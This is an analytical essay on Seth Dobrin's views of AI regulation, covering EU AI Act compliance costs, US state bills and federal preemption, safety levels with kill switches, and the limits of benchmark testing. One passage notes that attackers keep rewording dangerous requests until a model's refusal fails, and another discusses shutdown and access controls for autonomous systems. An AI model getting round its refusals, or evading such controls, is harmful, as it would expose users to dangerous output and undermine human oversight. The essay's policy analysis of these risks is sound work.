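The list is good evidence that the Act creates demand for compliance products. Dobrin's broader claim, that the Act drives innovation in AI, needs more evidence, because a compliance startup's revenue is a cost to the AI company that pays it. For AI companies to gain overall, benefits such as greater trust and faster sales have to exceed that cost, and he gives no figures for either.

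AI companies could plausibly gain from certification. Škopac said that suppliers spend a lot of time explaining their AI to buyers' procurement staff, and that a certification mark would give both sides a common language. If one assessment replaced twenty customer questionnaires, it could save money, especially for a small supplier unknown to buyers. The Standards Council also thought that ISO/IEC 42001 certification could give smaller companies a grounding in AI governance and make later certifications easier. But both organisations promote certification, and the pilot did not measure savings for small firms.

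Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that compliance would cost €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. For a startup that sells one such system and has annual revenue of €500,000, that would be between 4.8% and 8.1% of a year's revenue, compared with less than 0.01% for a company with revenue of €500 million. The high-risk duties have not started, so actual costs could be higher or lower.

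The Canadian pilot also suggests that small firms will find compliance hard. ATB had more than 5,000 employees and an established team for checking its models, yet it named a shortage of staff time as its biggest challenge. A startup would probably have no one assigned to documentation, though it would also have fewer systems to document.

The Act helps smaller companies by letting them use simplified technical documentation, and Dobrin's essay mentions lower assessment fees and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under official supervision. But the lower fees won't help most providers of Annex III systems, because they assess themselves and pay no notified body.

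Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act over-regulates high-risk AI and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed the problem. The delay is a problem for Dobrin's investment case. A founder who began work on LogKeeper AI in June 2024 could expect customers to need it by August 2026. The deadline is now December 2027, so the startup may have to pay its staff for another sixteen months before the law requires anyone to buy the product. The evidence supports Dobrin's prediction of a compliance market, though a later one than he expected. It does not show that the Act will increase innovation overall, and small companies that build high-risk systems have the most reason to doubt that it will.

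### Dobrin's business interests

Dobrin stood to benefit from the rules he recommended, because stricter rules would have brought business to two organisations he represented. He praised standards on television while he was president of an organisation that had written an assessment scheme and planned to license it to auditors. He called the Act a gold mine when writing on behalf of 1Infinity Ventures, which he described as "architected from the ground up" to support companies that solve compliance problems.

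This is a good reason to check what he leaves out. In the essay he acknowledges that compliance presents "significant challenges" but gives no costs, and an investor looking for compliance startups has little reason to dwell on them. But his interest doesn't make the argument wrong, because it has no bearing on whether good logs help a bank correct a mistaken refusal or whether a €40,000 bill keeps a startup out of the market.

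Through his work, he also saw first-hand how companies were preparing. He said few were ready for audits, which was awkward for the head of a certification programme to admit, although it helped explain why they should buy something less demanding first. He was also open about his interest as an investor, and in the introduction to the list he asked founders already working on one of the products to get in touch.

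## US federal and state rules

Dobrin's list of compliance products is based on European law, and he has said much less about what the United States should do. His views on US rules come mainly from two interview answers, an essay on AI safety, and the headline of another essay that mentions a national framework.

### The AI Bill of Rights and Congress

In October 2022 the White House's science policy office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It set out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Such systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect privacy. People should know when a system is in use and why it reached its result, and they should be able to turn to a human instead. A mortgage applicant, for example, would be told that software had scored the application, be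 given reasons for any refusal, and be able to appeal to a person. But the Blueprint was not binding, so a lender could ignore it without breaking any new rule, although older laws against discrimination in lending still applied.

When AI Business asked about the Blueprint a couple of months later, Dobrin called it "a great example of citizens of the world demanding protection". He said the government was "really stepping up", and he gave similar credit to Microsoft, IBM, Walmart and Amazon's cloud business AWS, which had recently joined his institute. He did not discuss the five principles or their lack of legal force. He then said AI would need regulation, which suggests he did not think voluntary principles were enough.

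At the end of the April 2023 PBS News Hour interview, Geoff Bennett suggested that the industry would have to police itself because technology was moving faster than legislation. Dobrin compared the situation to social media. He said that if Congress called in Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, it would probably get "about as good responses as Mark Zuckerberg did". He said members of Congress needed to educate themselves, and citizens who wanted governments to regulate AI should make it "a ballot box issue". He did not say what an American law should contain.

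Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee six weeks later and asked for an agency to license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one. Senators had a concrete proposal, so lack of knowledge was at most part of the problem. Dobrin's point about elections has held up better. On the eve of the November midterms, Lorica (2026) wrote in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that proposals to regulate the leading laboratories could be considered more seriously if Democrats won a chamber of Congress and a few governorships. The election would then matter for AI policy even if few people voted on AI.

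### Safety levels

In his September 2024 essay "Crash Testing, Seatbelts & Speed Limits" in *Silicon Sands News*, Dobrin sorted AI systems by AI Safety Levels, a scale that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2023 for its own models. Level 1 covers systems with no significant risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 systems show early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as giving instructions for harmful activities, and he placed many models of the time there. Level 3 systems increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and he wrote that they would need strict regulatory compliance, safety audits and "non-removable kill switches". Level 4 systems would act with a high degree of autonomy, and for them he mentioned proposals for a global regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

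This scale ranks a model by what it can do, regardless of who uses it, so as a basis for rules it differs from the outcome test he described on PBS. He also divides the sources of danger into the AI system, malicious attackers and ordinary users, who may trust its output too much. When he sets out the levels, he does not say which American authority should enforce them or who would control the kill switch.

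### Can AI have a crash test?

Comparisons like the one in the essay's title are still common. Rao (October 2026) reported in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that one of the scientists known as the godfathers of AI wanted governments to treat AI like medicine or aviation.

A crash test is useful because the same physics applies in the laboratory and on the road. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 25 miles per hour a car has about half the energy it has at 35, the speed of the US government's frontal crash test. If the seatbelts and crumple zone protect a dummy at 35, engineers have good reason to expect them to protect a similar driver in the same kind of crash at 25.

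*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that American and European regulators wrongly presume that benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, can validate an AI system as crash tests validate a car. Its main objection is that AI testing has no theory for predicting a system's behavior beyond the test. A language model learns statistical patterns from its training data, and nobody can calculate from its test answers how it will respond to a request that the test did not include.

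Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses all of them. If those requests were a random sample of the dangerous requests users will send, the developer could be 95% confident that the model fails less than about 0.3% of the time. That could still mean almost 3,000 failures in a million requests. In practice the sample isn't random, because attackers keep changing their wording until something works. An engineer testing a car can say that 25 miles per hour is milder than 35, but the developer has no similar way to show that a new wording is milder than those tested.

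Dobrin seems to have doubts about current tests. In July 2025 he published the essay "Broken Benchmarks", which Silicon Sands News lists with the subtitle "Why We're Measuring Everything Wrong and Missing What Matters Most".

Crash tests are only part of car safety. When someone dies in a crash in the United States, information from the accident report goes into a federal database, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System. 99% Invisible's *The Nut Behind the Wheel*, a podcast episode on car safety history, describes how carmakers, regulators and safety advocates search it for patterns. The data informs decisions about speed limits and compulsory seatbelts, the other two measures in Dobrin's title. Researchers can find out that people without seatbelts die more often even if they have no theory that predicts every crash.

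This is the best reply to the critics. It fits Dobrin's outcome test better than the crash test does, because comparing a bank's approval rates also means counting what happened to real people. Regulators could collect reports of AI failures in the same way and change the rules when they saw a pattern.

Self-driving cars show why both kinds of evidence are needed. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* attributes four crashes between October 2021 and March 2023 to faulty software, including one in which a driverless Cruise car hit the back of a bus. A conventional crash test could show how well that car protected its passengers, but not that its software would fail to avoid the bus. According to the article, such coding errors stay hidden until something goes wrong, and testing, mostly on real roads, is the key to reducing them.

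Regulators can learn from the database only after people have died. According to the podcast, there are more than 30,000 fatal crashes a year. Regulators can learn from failures in lending or hiring because these are frequent and each does limited damage, but they can't wait for a series of catastrophes from Level 4 systems. For those systems, controls that don't depend on predicting the model's behaviour, such as limiting who has access to it, are more useful. Dobrin's kill switch is one of these controls, though it only works if someone notices the problem in time.

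### California's two bills

On 29 September 2024, five days after Dobrin's essay appeared, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill applied to "covered models", mainly those that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have placed duties on the cloud companies that supply the computing power. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, describes the aim as avoiding the "more catastrophic possibilities" that experts had warned about. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, wrote that the bill had spurred debate about government's role in regulating AI, especially below the national level.

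Dobrin is not known to have commented on SB 1047, but his other remarks give some support to both the bill and its veto. The bill included a shutdown capability and audits, which he had just recommended for Level 3 systems in his safety levels. Governor Newsom's objection, however, was close to the outcome test Dobrin had described on PBS. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill did not consider whether a company used a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

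Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Before the signing, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it a "watered-down" measure from the same senator, Scott Wiener. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reports that AI companies still opposed it as the first step towards heavier rules. Its incident reports resemble the fatality database more than a crash test, because the state learns from what has already gone wrong. Dobrin has no known position on SB 53 either.

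### Federal preemption

Albergotti also reported that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason for a federal block on state AI laws. Such a block is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails when the two conflict or when Congress intends to regulate a field alone.

Republicans in Congress had already tried this in 2025 by adding a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* says the moratorium would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws specifically about AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Supporters tried to save it by shortening it to five years, exempting "generally applicable" laws and tying it to new federal broadband money, according to LawAI, a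 legal research institute. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but sees continuing pressure to centralise authority. By November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering a second attempt through the annual defence bill, with President Trump's public support. Alvarez (2025), who opposed this attempt, described it in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Congress passed the defence bill without the provision. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

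The United States probably had no comprehensive national AI law by 2 November 2026, when Lorica's preview treated federal rules for the leading laboratories as proposals still waiting for a serious hearing. It is unconfirmed whether Congress or the courts have displaced any state AI law since the executive order.

### What a national framework could mean

Dobrin came closest to discussing preemption in an essay on 11 February 2025, three months before the House passed the moratorium. According to Silicon Sands News, the essay was titled "U.S. AI Executive Orders Shape Free-Market Development and Investment" and subtitled "The Need for a Streamlined National Framework". Trump had signed new orders on AI and technology in January, and Axios (2025) reported that they required officials to review and freeze policies from the Biden administration's AI order. Neither the title nor the subtitle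 mentions the states, and there is no known statement by Dobrin on preemption.

A week later he published "2025 Paris AI Action Summit: Key Insights & Implications", with a subtitle about investing in AI safety "at a crossroads". Just Security noted that the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to join the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which 60 other nations supported. Dobrin's view of the refusal is not clear from the essay's title.

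If the February subtitle expresses his own view, it is compatible with his praise for the EU AI Act, which is itself a single framework for all 27 member states. According to its first recital, member states may not impose their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows it, which in American terms is preemption.

The EU AI Act replaced national rules with common duties, while the moratorium, according to LawAI, would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing". If a lender worked in three states that each required a different bias audit, a federal law requiring one good audit would cut its costs and still protect applicants. A moratorium would also cut the lender's costs, but applicants would lose all three audits and have to rely on general laws such as fair lending laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025)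 accepts that preemption could in principle bring consistent rules and simpler compliance for developers nationwide. Whether preemption would protect the public depends on what the federal rules require.

"Streamlined" could describe either the single audit or the moratorium. The single audit fits better with Dobrin's statement that AI needs regulation and his later call for a body like the Food and Drug Administration. It is also not obviously the more profitable option for him as an investor, since compliance startups would have more to sell under fifty different state laws.

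Even a strong national framework has a disadvantage if it prevents states from adding their own rules. When the EU postponed its duties for credit-scoring systems by sixteen months, the delay applied in every member state. If Washington delayed similar duties, mortgage applicants across the country would have to wait for protection, and California could not pass its own law in the meantime.
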